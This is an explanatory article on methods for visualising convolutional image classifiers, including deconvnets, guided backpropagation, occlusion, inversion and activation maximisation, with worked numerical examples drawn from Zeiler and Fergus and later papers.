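# What visualisation of convolutional networks asks: layer patterns, maximally exciting images, occlusion and pixel changes

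## Convolutional networks and the questions asked about them

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a series of layers to produce a prediction, usually the name of the thing in the picture. Most of the computation in those layers uses small grids of numbers called filters. Training on labelled photographs, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, so even the people who built a network may have little idea what a given filter is for. Visualisation means making pictures to find out what the filters do.

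The pictures are used to answer different questions, which are easy to mix up. Researchers can look for images that make some part of the network respond strongly, or construct the image that would make it respond most. They can also start from a single photograph and either cover part of it to see how the output changes, or work out how small changes to its pixels would alter the prediction.

Part of this programme came from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly when a bar of light had a certain position and orientation. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the search for images that excite an artificial neuron as the same method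 applied to a machine. The interest in pixel changes comes from statistics, where people who fit linear models have long judged an input's importance by its coefficient.

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), *Image Classification with CNNs*, and transformers have taken over since. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every list with information from the others. Researchers have asked the same questions about transformers as about convolutional networks. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, synthesised images that maximally activate chosen neurons of a transformer, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*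 (2025) applied the same objective to three convolutional networks and a transformer. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people labelled about 6,600 features across all layers by looking at the images and patches that activate each one most.

### One image through eight layers

Many of the best-known pictures come from a network that Zeiler and Fergus trained for *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The network has eight layers: five convolutional, two fully connected and one output layer. Its design closely follows the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition, with an error rate of 16.4% against 26.2% for the runner-up's published result.

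The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A **filter** is a small grid of weights. To apply it at one place in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, plus a constant called the bias. For example, a filter with three weights, (1, 0, −1), and a bias of zero gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on a row of three pixels that goes from bright to dark, (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). It gives 0 on a row of uniform brightness and −0.8 on a row that goes from dark to bright, (0.1, 0.9, 0.9). So this filter measures one kind of edge. **Convolution** means sliding the same filter across the whole image and recording the result at every position.

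Each filter in the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network is 7 pixels wide and 7 high and covers all three colours, so it has 147 weights and a bias. It moves two pixels at a time (the stride) and, with one pixel of padding at the edge, fits in 110 positions across and 110 down. The 110 by 110 grid of results from one filter is a **channel**, or feature map. Each number in the grid is a **neuron**, and its value for a given image is its **activation**. The layer has 96 filters, so it has 96 channels and about 1.16 million neurons.

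All the neurons in a channel share one set of weights because, as Stanford CS231n's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* explain, an edge worth detecting in one place is probably worth detecting elsewhere too. With shared weights, the first layer needs 96 × 148 = 14,208 adjustable numbers instead of the roughly 172 million it would need if every neuron had its own.

The network then applies the **ReLU** (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the three-pixel example, the bright-to-dark edge still gives 0.8, but the dark-to-bright edge now gives 0, the same as no edge. Without a step like this, the stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one big weighted sum.

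**Max pooling** then shrinks each channel from a 110 by 110 grid to 55 by 55. The network takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 block, moving two positions at a time. This discards some information about exact position, so a pattern that shifts by a pixel or so often gives the same result. A further step rescales the values across channels.

The second layer works the same way, with 256 filters of 5 by 5. Its input has 96 channels instead of three colours, and since a filter always spans the full depth of its input, each one has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights. One can print a first-layer filter as a tiny colour picture because its weights apply directly to red, green and blue. A second-layer filter has 96 planes of weights on quantities that are not colours, and there is no obvious way to print it that would mean anything to a viewer, which is the practical reason visualisation needs special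 methods.

After pooling, the second layer's output has 256 channels of 13 by 13. Layers three, four and five apply 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3, and a last pooling step reduces the output to 256 channels of 6 by 6.

The part of the image that can affect a neuron is its **receptive field**, which is larger for neurons deeper in this stack. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for its size, in which each step adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the distance in image pixels between neighbouring values of its input. The first convolution covers 7 pixels. Its outputs lie 2 pixels apart, so the 3-wide pooling adds 2 × 2 and makes 11. The pooled values lie 4 pixels apart, so the 5-wide second convolution adds 4 × 4 and makes 27. Continuing this way gives 75, 107 and 139 pixels for layers three, four and five.

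These figures are upper limits. A pixel in the middle of the field can affect the neuron through many more routes across the layers than a pixel at the corner. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape and covers only a fraction of the theoretical area.

The sixth layer drops the spatial grid and treats the remaining 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers as one list. It is **fully connected**, meaning that each of its 4,096 neurons computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list, so the layer has almost 38 million weights. The seventh layer has another 4,096 neurons of the same kind. The last layer produces one number for each class, the **class score**, written S_c for class c.

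Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The **softmax** turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_C))

It matters whether one studies a class's score or its probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, with scores of 2.5 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.82. If the second score drops to 0, that probability rises to 0.92, although the first score has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used scores to construct images for a class, since an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

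### The gradient, and how backpropagation computes it

Several of the methods use the gradient of an output with respect to the input. This gradient is a list with one entry for every input number, and each entry is the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly while the others stayed the same. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the list has 150,528 entries.

One could estimate this list of rates by changing each number slightly in turn and running the network again, but that takes 150,528 extra runs. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single pass from the output back to the pixels. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented it as a way of training networks. It applies the chain rule. When one quantity affects another through intermediate steps, the chain rule multiplies the rates along each route and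 adds the results from all the routes.

For example, suppose the edge filter is applied to three pixels, p, q and r, and its ReLU output enters a class score with a weight of 2, contributing 2·ReLU(p − r). For the row (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), we work backwards from the score.

- The score changes at a rate of 2 with the ReLU's output.
- The ReLU's output changes at a rate of 1 with its input, because that input, 0.8, is positive.
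- The input changes at rates of 1, 0 and −1 with the three pixels.

Multiplying gives a gradient of (2, 0, −2). If p goes up by 0.05, the score goes up by 0.1. The same filter and weights give a gradient of (0, 0, 0) for a different image, the reversed row (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), because the ReLU's input is −0.8 and its output stays at zero under any small change.

Real networks need only a few such rules, which Simonyan and his co-authors set out layer by layer. Going backwards through a convolution means convolving the signal with the flipped filter. A ReLU passes the backward signal wherever its input was positive on the forward run and blocks it everywhere else. Max pooling sends the signal only to the position in each block that held the largest value.

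According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), finding the gradient of a single output takes less than six times as much computation as one run of the network, and typically two to three times, however many inputs there are. But it needs memory to store values from the forward sweep for use in the backward one.

During training, the images stay fixed and the software uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Visualisation uses the same machinery but keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels.

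### Four questions as formulas

Let x be an image and f(x) the number under study, which may be the activation of one neuron, the largest activation in a channel, or a class score. The trained weights stay fixed throughout.

**Which images in a set make f large?** Given a collection D of real images, the task is to find

the images x in D with the largest f(x).

The search keeps the neuron and the collection of images fixed and varies the choice of image. Finding the patterns a whole layer responds to means repeating the search for each of its channels, as Zeiler and Fergus did with the nine strongest activations per channel. The answer describes the network in general rather than its response to one photograph, but it is only as general as the collection, which, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, may not contain the most informative image for a neuron.

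**Which image maximises f?**

x* = argmax f(x), over all possible images x

Only the network and the choice of f are fixed now. The search runs over all possible arrays of pixel values, the vast majority of which look nothing like photographs. Because it doesn't start from a particular photograph, this too is a question about the network in general.

**How far does f fall when region R is replaced?** Here one particular image x₀ is given, along with a fill value v, such as grey, to put in place of the covered pixels:

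drop(R) = f(x₀) − f(x₀ with region R set to v)

The image x₀ and the fill value stay fixed while the covered region moves. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, slid a grey square across a photograph. The drop in output can be negative, which means that the output rose when the region was covered. The resulting map holds for x₀, and another photograph of the same object may give a different one.

**What is the derivative of f at x?**

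g = ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x₀

The gradient g measures how one output f changes when each pixel of a fixed image x₀ changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Close to x₀ it gives a straight-line approximation, f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g·(x − x₀), which need not hold further away. The gradient therefore describes only one output, for one image and its immediate surroundings. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, so changing pixels alters the prediction only when another score overtakes the highest. The natural f for studying changes in the prediction is therefore the difference between two scores.

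If networks were linear, there would be little point in separating the four questions. Suppose f(x) = w·x + b, with pixels between 0 and 1. The gradient is w for every image. The maximising image sets a pixel to 1 where its weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative. Blacking out a region lowers f by the sum of weight times pixel value inside it, and the top images in a collection are those with the largest dot product with w. All four answers come from the same weights, but adding a ReLU is enough to break this agreement.

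### A four-pixel example

The smallest useful case has an image of four pixels, a, b, c and d, each between 0 and 1, and a single class score:

S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c

The image to explain is (a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Since a + b = 2, the minimum is 1, and S = 2·1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Pixels a and b are like two patches that carry the same evidence, such as a dog's two ears, when seeing one is as good as seeing both. Pixel c is a separate, weaker piece of evidence, and d is background that does not affect the score. The levelling-off is an old test case. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used an even smaller network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is equivalent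 to min(1, x).

Although the formula contains a minimum, ordinary ReLUs can build it. For any u ≥ 0,

min(1, u) = u − ReLU(u − 1)

When u is at most 1, the ReLU gives zero and u is left. When u is larger, the ReLU gives u − 1, and the subtraction leaves exactly 1. With u = a + b, the score becomes the output of a network with three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(c)

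S = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

The ReLUs in h₁ and h₃ change nothing, because pixel values are never negative. For the image (1, 1, 0.5, 0) the hidden neurons take the values 2, 1 and 0.5, and the score is 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, as before.

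## Which patterns each layer responds to

The hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ of the four-pixel network form a layer small enough to understand completely, but there is still more than one way to describe what the layer responds to.

The obvious way to describe what a layer responds to is one neuron at a time. Neuron h₁ responds to brightness in a or b, h₂ responds only to the part of a + b that exceeds 1, and h₃ responds to c.

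We can also ask how much information about the image the layer as a whole preserves. For the image (1, 1, 0.5, 0), the activations are (2, 1, 0.5). A sum of 2 requires a = b = 1, and c has to be 0.5, so the activations determine a, b and c but carry no information about d. The image (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0) gives (1, 0, 0.5). For a and b, these activations determine only their sum, since (0.3, 0.7) or (0.5, 0.5) would have produced the same numbers.

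One can also ask what a simple classifier could read off the layer. Suppose the pixels a and b are each 0 or 1, and the task is to pick out images in which exactly one of them is bright. No weighted sum of the two pixels with a cut-off can do this, but a weighted sum of the hidden units can, because h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 when exactly one pixel is bright and 0 otherwise. So the layer contains less information than the image but makes this fact easier to extract.

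Researchers have also projected single activations in real networks back to the pixels, tried to reconstruct whole photographs from a layer's output, and trained classifiers on that output. The results can seem to conflict if readers forget which method produced each one.

### Projecting one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards from a single activation to find out what activates a neuron in a deeper layer. Their tool, the **deconvnet** (deconvolutional network), reuses the trained network's filters in reverse order and needs no training of its own.

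1. Run a photograph through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each block held the largest value. These records are the **switches**.
2. Choose one activation in the layer under study and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the block.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
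5. Apply the transposed filters, which in practice means the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, until the signal reaches the pixels.

For example, suppose the edge filter (1, 0, −1) slides along a row of five pixels, (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). It gives 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Max pooling over these three values keeps 0.8, and the switch records the middle position. On the way back, unpooling turns 0.8 into (0, 0.8, 0). Rectifying changes nothing, and the transposed filter places a copy of the original filter, multiplied by 0.8, at the middle position. The result is (0, 0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which shows a bright-to-dark edge where the row had one.

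The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes the reversed layer as another convolution that uses transposed versions of the same filters. It does not exactly undo the original convolution, despite the name "deconvolution".

It is also very nearly backpropagation. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures layer by layer and found that they treat convolution and max pooling identically, because the switches do the same job as the gradient's max-pooling rule. They part ways at the ReLU. (Zeiler and Fergus also leave out the step that rescales values across channels.)

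Suppose a ReLU layer receives the input (2, −1) on the forward pass, and the signal coming back from the layer above is (−3, 4). The table includes **guided backpropagation**, a later method that combines the other two rules.

| Method | Passes the signal where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the forward input was positive | (−3, 0) |
| Deconvnet | the returning signal is positive | (0, 4) |
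| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0) |

The gradient's −3 means that raising this neuron would lower the output, and its 0 means that the other neuron was off for this photograph. The deconvnet discards the −3 and lets the 4 through the neuron that was off. Its result is therefore not the derivative of the activation and doesn't show the effect of changing a pixel. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule, but they mention in a footnote that it gave much less clear pictures, so they chose between the rules by how the pictures looked.

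In the four-pixel example, a signal of 1 at the score S sends (2, −2, 1) back to the three hidden neurons. The gradient keeps all three values, and the contributions of h₁ and h₂ to pixels a and b cancel, which leaves (0, 0, 1, 0). The deconvnet drops the −2 and gives (2, 2, 1, 0). This is exactly twice the image, (1, 1, 0.5, 0), but only by coincidence, because the deconvnet would give the same result for any image, including a black one. It takes only the pooling switches from the forward run, and this network has no pooling.

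In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier that shrinks its channels with strided convolutions instead of max pooling. Without using a photograph, they could draw what a filter responds to in the lowest three layers, but in higher layers the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure. They attribute this to invariance. A neuron that responds to a dog in many poses has no single pattern to draw, so visualising it requires a particular photograph.

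"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" proposed guided backpropagation, which replaces the information about the photograph that switches would supply with the pattern of which ReLUs were on during the forward run. To compare the methods fairly, the paper added 2 by 2 max pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have disadvantaged the deconvnet, the paper repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures.

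### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of channels in each layer, found each channel's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation photographs, and printed each activation's projection beside the patch of the photograph that produced it.

Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to lines of text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs. The projections from layer 5 showed entire objects, including keyboards and dogs, in varying poses.

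The nine patches for one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common, because the objects in them were all different. The projections highlighted the grass in the background, which someone looking only at the patches could easily have missed.

As a check, they slid a grey square over some of the photographs and recorded the total activity in the strongest layer 5 channel. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region the projection marked. This is good evidence that the projections mark the right region, but weaker evidence that the channel responds to the structure they show there, because the square hides everything in the region.

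The first version of the paper also tests invariance without using projections. The test measured how far the activations moved when five photographs were shifted, rotated and rescaled by varying amounts. Small changes had a dramatic effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The predicted probability stayed fairly stable when the object was shifted or rescaled, but generally not when it was rotated, except for an object that looks similar when turned, such as an entertainment centre.

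They also followed the channels through training. The network trained for 70 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. A channel's projection sometimes jumped from one epoch to the next because a different photograph had become the strongest one for that channel.

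Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and his colleagues, usually called AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely, and they blamed the first layer's stride of four pixels. So they shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the stride to 2. On the validation set, the top-5 error (the share of photographs whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses) was 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet and 16.5% for the new design.

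The 1.6-point improvement may not be entirely due to the two changes. The redesign also altered the stride of the second layer and connected every channel to every channel in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had left out some connections so that it could run on two graphics cards. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for each change. Still, the pictures suggested a fault and a repair, and the repaired network performed better.

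### Does a projection show the neuron or the photograph?

A projection depends on both the starting neuron and the switches, which come from the photograph. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested which matters more. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and froze the switches and the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. They then started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from the last layer. They concluded that such pictures describe individual neurons poorly, especially deep ones.

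In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why this happens. They begin with an untrained network that has random filters, a ReLU and random weights from the ReLU to the class scores.

Suppose a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), is passed to four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively and get through the ReLU. Guided backpropagation adds up filters that got through, using only positive weights. With equal weights of 1, the sum is (2, 0), which is twice the patch. The gradient adds up the same filters but allows weights of either sign. With weights of 1 and −1, it gives (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch. A deconvnet without pooling uses positive weights but ignores which filters responded, so it adds up a random selection from all four.

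With many random filters, the unequal weights average out. If the entries of a filter w are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation s, and y is the patch, then

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (s/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) is 1 for a filter that responds and 0 for one that doesn't. The average points in the direction of the patch, and the class one asked about appears nowhere in it. Max pooling brings the deconvnet into line with guided backpropagation, because the largest value in a block usually belongs to a filter that responded positively, and the switches then select those filters.

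Their experiments support this. In a random network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat, while the gradient and the deconvnet produced noise. After they added max pooling, the deconvnet produced the cat as well. Small filters are essential. In a fully connected network, where each neuron takes the entire image as input, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

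After training, only part of the image is recovered, because the filters respond to edges and other particular patterns, and patches without those patterns drop out. The picture is cleaner and more convincing, but much the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network. The pictures differed far less with the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than with the gradient. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

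Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained similar results with a wider set of methods. They fed two random signals into the top of a network and followed them down through the layers. With the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, so most of the difference between them was lost.

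Gu and Tresp (2019) replied in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*. They made a guided backpropagation map for each class in photographs that contain objects of several classes. The maps marked almost exactly the same pixels, as Nie and colleagues would predict, but the average values in two maps differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average. People normally rescale maps before displaying them, which hides this difference.

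A difference in averages could mean only that one map is a brighter copy of the other, and Sixt and colleagues point out that a difference in scale can remain when the signals line up. Gu and Tresp rescaled two maps, subtracted one from the other and used what was left to mark pixels. On photographs altered to fool the network, disturbing these pixels restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing those chosen by other methods. The maps therefore do seem to hold some information about where the evidence for a class lies, but the picture people usually look at doesn't show it without the subtraction.

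This objection to Zeiler and Fergus is strongest for layer 5, where their claim about whole objects is also the most interesting. Nie and colleagues tested class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus projected single channels in layers 2 to 5. But Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the last pooling layer of AlexNet and found that the choice of neuron made little difference there too, though their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones and they could not get the original network. The grass channel is a partial exception. A plain copy of the photographs would also have shown the objects in the foreground, so the projections probably did reflect something about that channel. Zeiler and Fergus could have settled this by projecting a different channel from the same patches.

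The objection doesn't apply to the patches themselves, because finding them requires only running the network forward. If all nine patches show dogs, then dogs excite the channel, whatever image the deconvnet produces.

### Rebuilding the photograph from a whole layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, left single neurons aside and asked what information a layer keeps. Write Φ(x) for all the activations of a layer on image x, and Φ₀ for the activations that a particular photograph produced. They searched for

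x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The fraction measures how far the layer's activations on x are from the target. The penalty R(x) grows when pixel values are extreme or neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient with respect to the pixels for several hundred steps. Unlike the deconvnet, it uses no switches from the layers below, so whatever it recovers must come from the layer's activations or the penalty.

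If a layer ignores some difference between images, many images fit its activations equally well, and repeated searches find different ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to measure invariance. They found that several layers keep photographically accurate information about the image and that reconstructions from deeper layers vary more. From the 1,000 class scores of an AlexNet-type network, they produced five visibly different versions of one photograph that all give practically the same scores.

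One can also rebuild the image from only some of a layer's channels. In the longer paper *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), reconstructions from one group of channels captured mainly colour, and those from another captured sharp edges and brightness, although nobody had designed the network to separate these features.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) came to a different view of the upper layers in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. For each layer of AlexNet, they trained a second network to reconstruct the original photograph from that layer's activations. Because training minimises the squared error, this network's best possible output is the average of all the natural images that fit the activations. The average is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur shows what the layer has discarded.

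Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the input but lost some fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But the second network recovered the colours and rough position of large objects even from the class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers were sharper but had lost both colour and position.

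Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for any image that matches the activations and isn't too jagged, even if its colours are wrong, while Dosovitskiy and Brox looked for the likeliest photograph. The activations may contain too little colour information to steer the first search but enough for a trained network to use.

However, the second network can also fill in details that it learned in training. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried their method on older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from black-and-white pictures. The reconstructions often had the right colours for sky, sea and grass, although the descriptions contained no colour, because the network had learned which colours these usually have. Correct colour in a reconstruction from AlexNet therefore does not prove that the layer kept the colour. The correct position of an object is better evidence of what the layer kept, since a dog,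 for example, can be anywhere in a photograph.

Training for classification causes some of the information loss in the upper layers. When Dosovitskiy and Brox let AlexNet's own weights adjust to help with reconstruction, the error from the upper layers fell substantially, and they could recover the photograph almost perfectly from the fifth layer. A layer of that size can therefore hold nearly the whole image, although classification doesn't require it to.

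Mahendran and Vedaldi later used this kind of trained network to measure how much the deconvnet's extra information helps. Adding both the switches and the on-off pattern of the ReLUs gave an error 15% lower than adding the switches alone and 46% lower than adding the ReLU pattern alone. The switches therefore contain much of the information in the photograph, as one would expect if they determine most of what a deconvnet draws.

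### What a classifier can read from each layer

Photographic detail is of limited use for naming objects. To test how useful each layer is for this task, Zeiler and Fergus kept the first few layers of their ImageNet network fixed and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that decides by weighted sums, on top of them. They used two other collections of photographs named after their numbers of object categories, training on 30 images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256. They also removed from the ImageNet training set the few photographs that appear in the Caltech collections.

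| Classifier trained on | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| Layer 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| Layer 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| Layer 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Layer 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| Layer 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

The rise from 44.8% to 86.2% means that the categories have become easier to separate with a weighted sum, just as "exactly one of a and b" became easy in the four-pixel network. Layer 5 cannot contain more information about the photograph than layer 1, because the network computes layer 5 entirely from layer 1's output and cannot recover anything that layer 1 has lost. The rise is therefore consistent with the reconstruction results, which are best for the early layers.

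The improvement depends on training with a lot of data. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on the Caltech-101 images, reached only 46.5%. The improvement also levels off on Caltech-101, where layer 7 is no better than layer 5, although on the larger collection layer 7 is still six points ahead.

These patterns do not mean that each layer has a fixed function. When Zeiler and Fergus removed layers 3 and 4 from their copy of AlexNet and retrained the rest from scratch, top-5 error rose from 18.1% to 22.1%. Removing layers 6 and 7 instead raised it to 22.4%, and removing all four raised it to 50.1%. The network can still do fairly well without layers 3 and 4, where one would have looked for textures and dog faces, presumably because the remaining layers learn to do some of the same work.

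### Testing "edges, textures, parts, objects"

In the standard account, which is based on Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, a convolutional network first finds edges, then combines them into textures, then parts, and finally objects. The evidence so far fits this account as a rough description of increasing complexity, but the account has problems if taken more literally.

The same kind of pattern can first appear at different layers in different networks. Gabor filters, which are striped patches that detect edges at a particular angle, usually appear in the first layer. In the network without pooling that Springenberg and colleagues trained, they appeared only in the third.

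In the first version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether layer 5 responds to parts of objects. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, for example the left eye. If layer 5 represents eyes as such, covering an eye should change its activations in a similar way for every dog. They scored how often the changes disagreed in direction from dog to dog, so a lower score means more consistency. The scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen places. At layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared, with scores of about 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random places. This supports the idea that layer 5 registers parts of a face, but the experiment used only five dogs and no other kind of object.

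In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced *Network Dissection*, which replaced judgement by eye with a numerical score. The method uses images in which people have labelled the areas showing each concept. There are more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each channel, the method marks the places where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5% and compares them with the areas labelled for a concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

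In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more part and object detectors appeared by the fifth. The same general order therefore appears when people's labels replace a researcher's impression. The threshold is lenient, though. Two areas of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels, because 8 of the 192 pixels they cover together is about 0.042. A channel labelled "dog" may miss most dogs and may also respond to other things.

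Researchers have disputed the last step, from parts to whole objects, the most. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) by making images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these images, drawn from 16 categories, to people and to networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. If the upper layers assembled whole objects from their parts, one would expect shape to have more influence on the network's answers.

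Changing the training images can reverse a network's texture bias without changing its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on a version of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When shape and texture conflicted in a test image, the network then chose the shape about 81% of the time.

Tom Burgert and colleagues reject the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They object to forcing a network to choose between shape and texture, which could mislead. Suppose a network adds 1.0 to a category's score for a matching shape and 1.1 for a matching texture. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 1.1 and "cat" gets 1.0. The network would choose the category matching the texture every time, even though it relies on shape and texture almost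 equally in an ordinary photograph.

Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much performance dropped. By this test, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small pieces of an object rather than its overall outline. More recent training methods and architectures reduce that dependence. Networks for medical images rely more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

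One experiment measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and the other measures how much worse it performs without one of them. Suppressing a cue seems the better guide to how a network handles ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. But neither result fits well with a network that recognises objects by their overall form. If the nine patches that most strongly activate a layer 5 channel all show dogs, the channel could be responding to fur or to the curve of a muzzle.

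The deconvnet's pictures don't help much in deciding between these. Sixt and colleagues observe that the deconvnet and similar methods tend to draw the contours of objects, even though Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks are more sensitive to texture. If the contours come largely from the photograph, they would appear in the picture whether or not the channel uses them.

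## Which image excites a neuron most

Zeiler and Fergus chose the strongest patches for each channel from ImageNet's validation photographs, so they could only find patterns that were already in that collection. An alternative is to search all possible pixel values for the image that gives the highest activation. Both searches maximise the same activation, f(x), but they often return very different images, and the second needs substantial extra constraints to produce an image that people can recognise.

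### Searching a collection

A dataset search runs the network on every image and keeps the ones with the highest f(x). The results are real images, and one can also look at images that excite the neuron only moderately. The images are hard to interpret, however. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that it is unclear how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each one caused the activation. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the photograph that most excites a neuron shows a bird on a branch, the neuron may be responding to either the bird or the branch.

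The four-pixel network, with S = 2·min(1, a + b) + c, has the same problem. Suppose the collection contains four images:

| Image (a, b, c, d) | Score S |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3.0 |
| (1, 0, 0.9, 0.9) | 2.9 |
| (0, 1, 0.8, 1) | 2.8 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2.0 |

Here d is bright whenever c is, much as photographs of boats usually contain water. The three highest-scoring images all have a bright d, so someone looking at them would reasonably conclude that the network responds to d, even though d does not affect the score.

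This is the main argument for constructing images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, say that optimisation separates what causes a neuron's behaviour from what merely accompanies the causes. In the example, the gradient of S with respect to d is always zero, so a search that follows the gradient does not brighten d.

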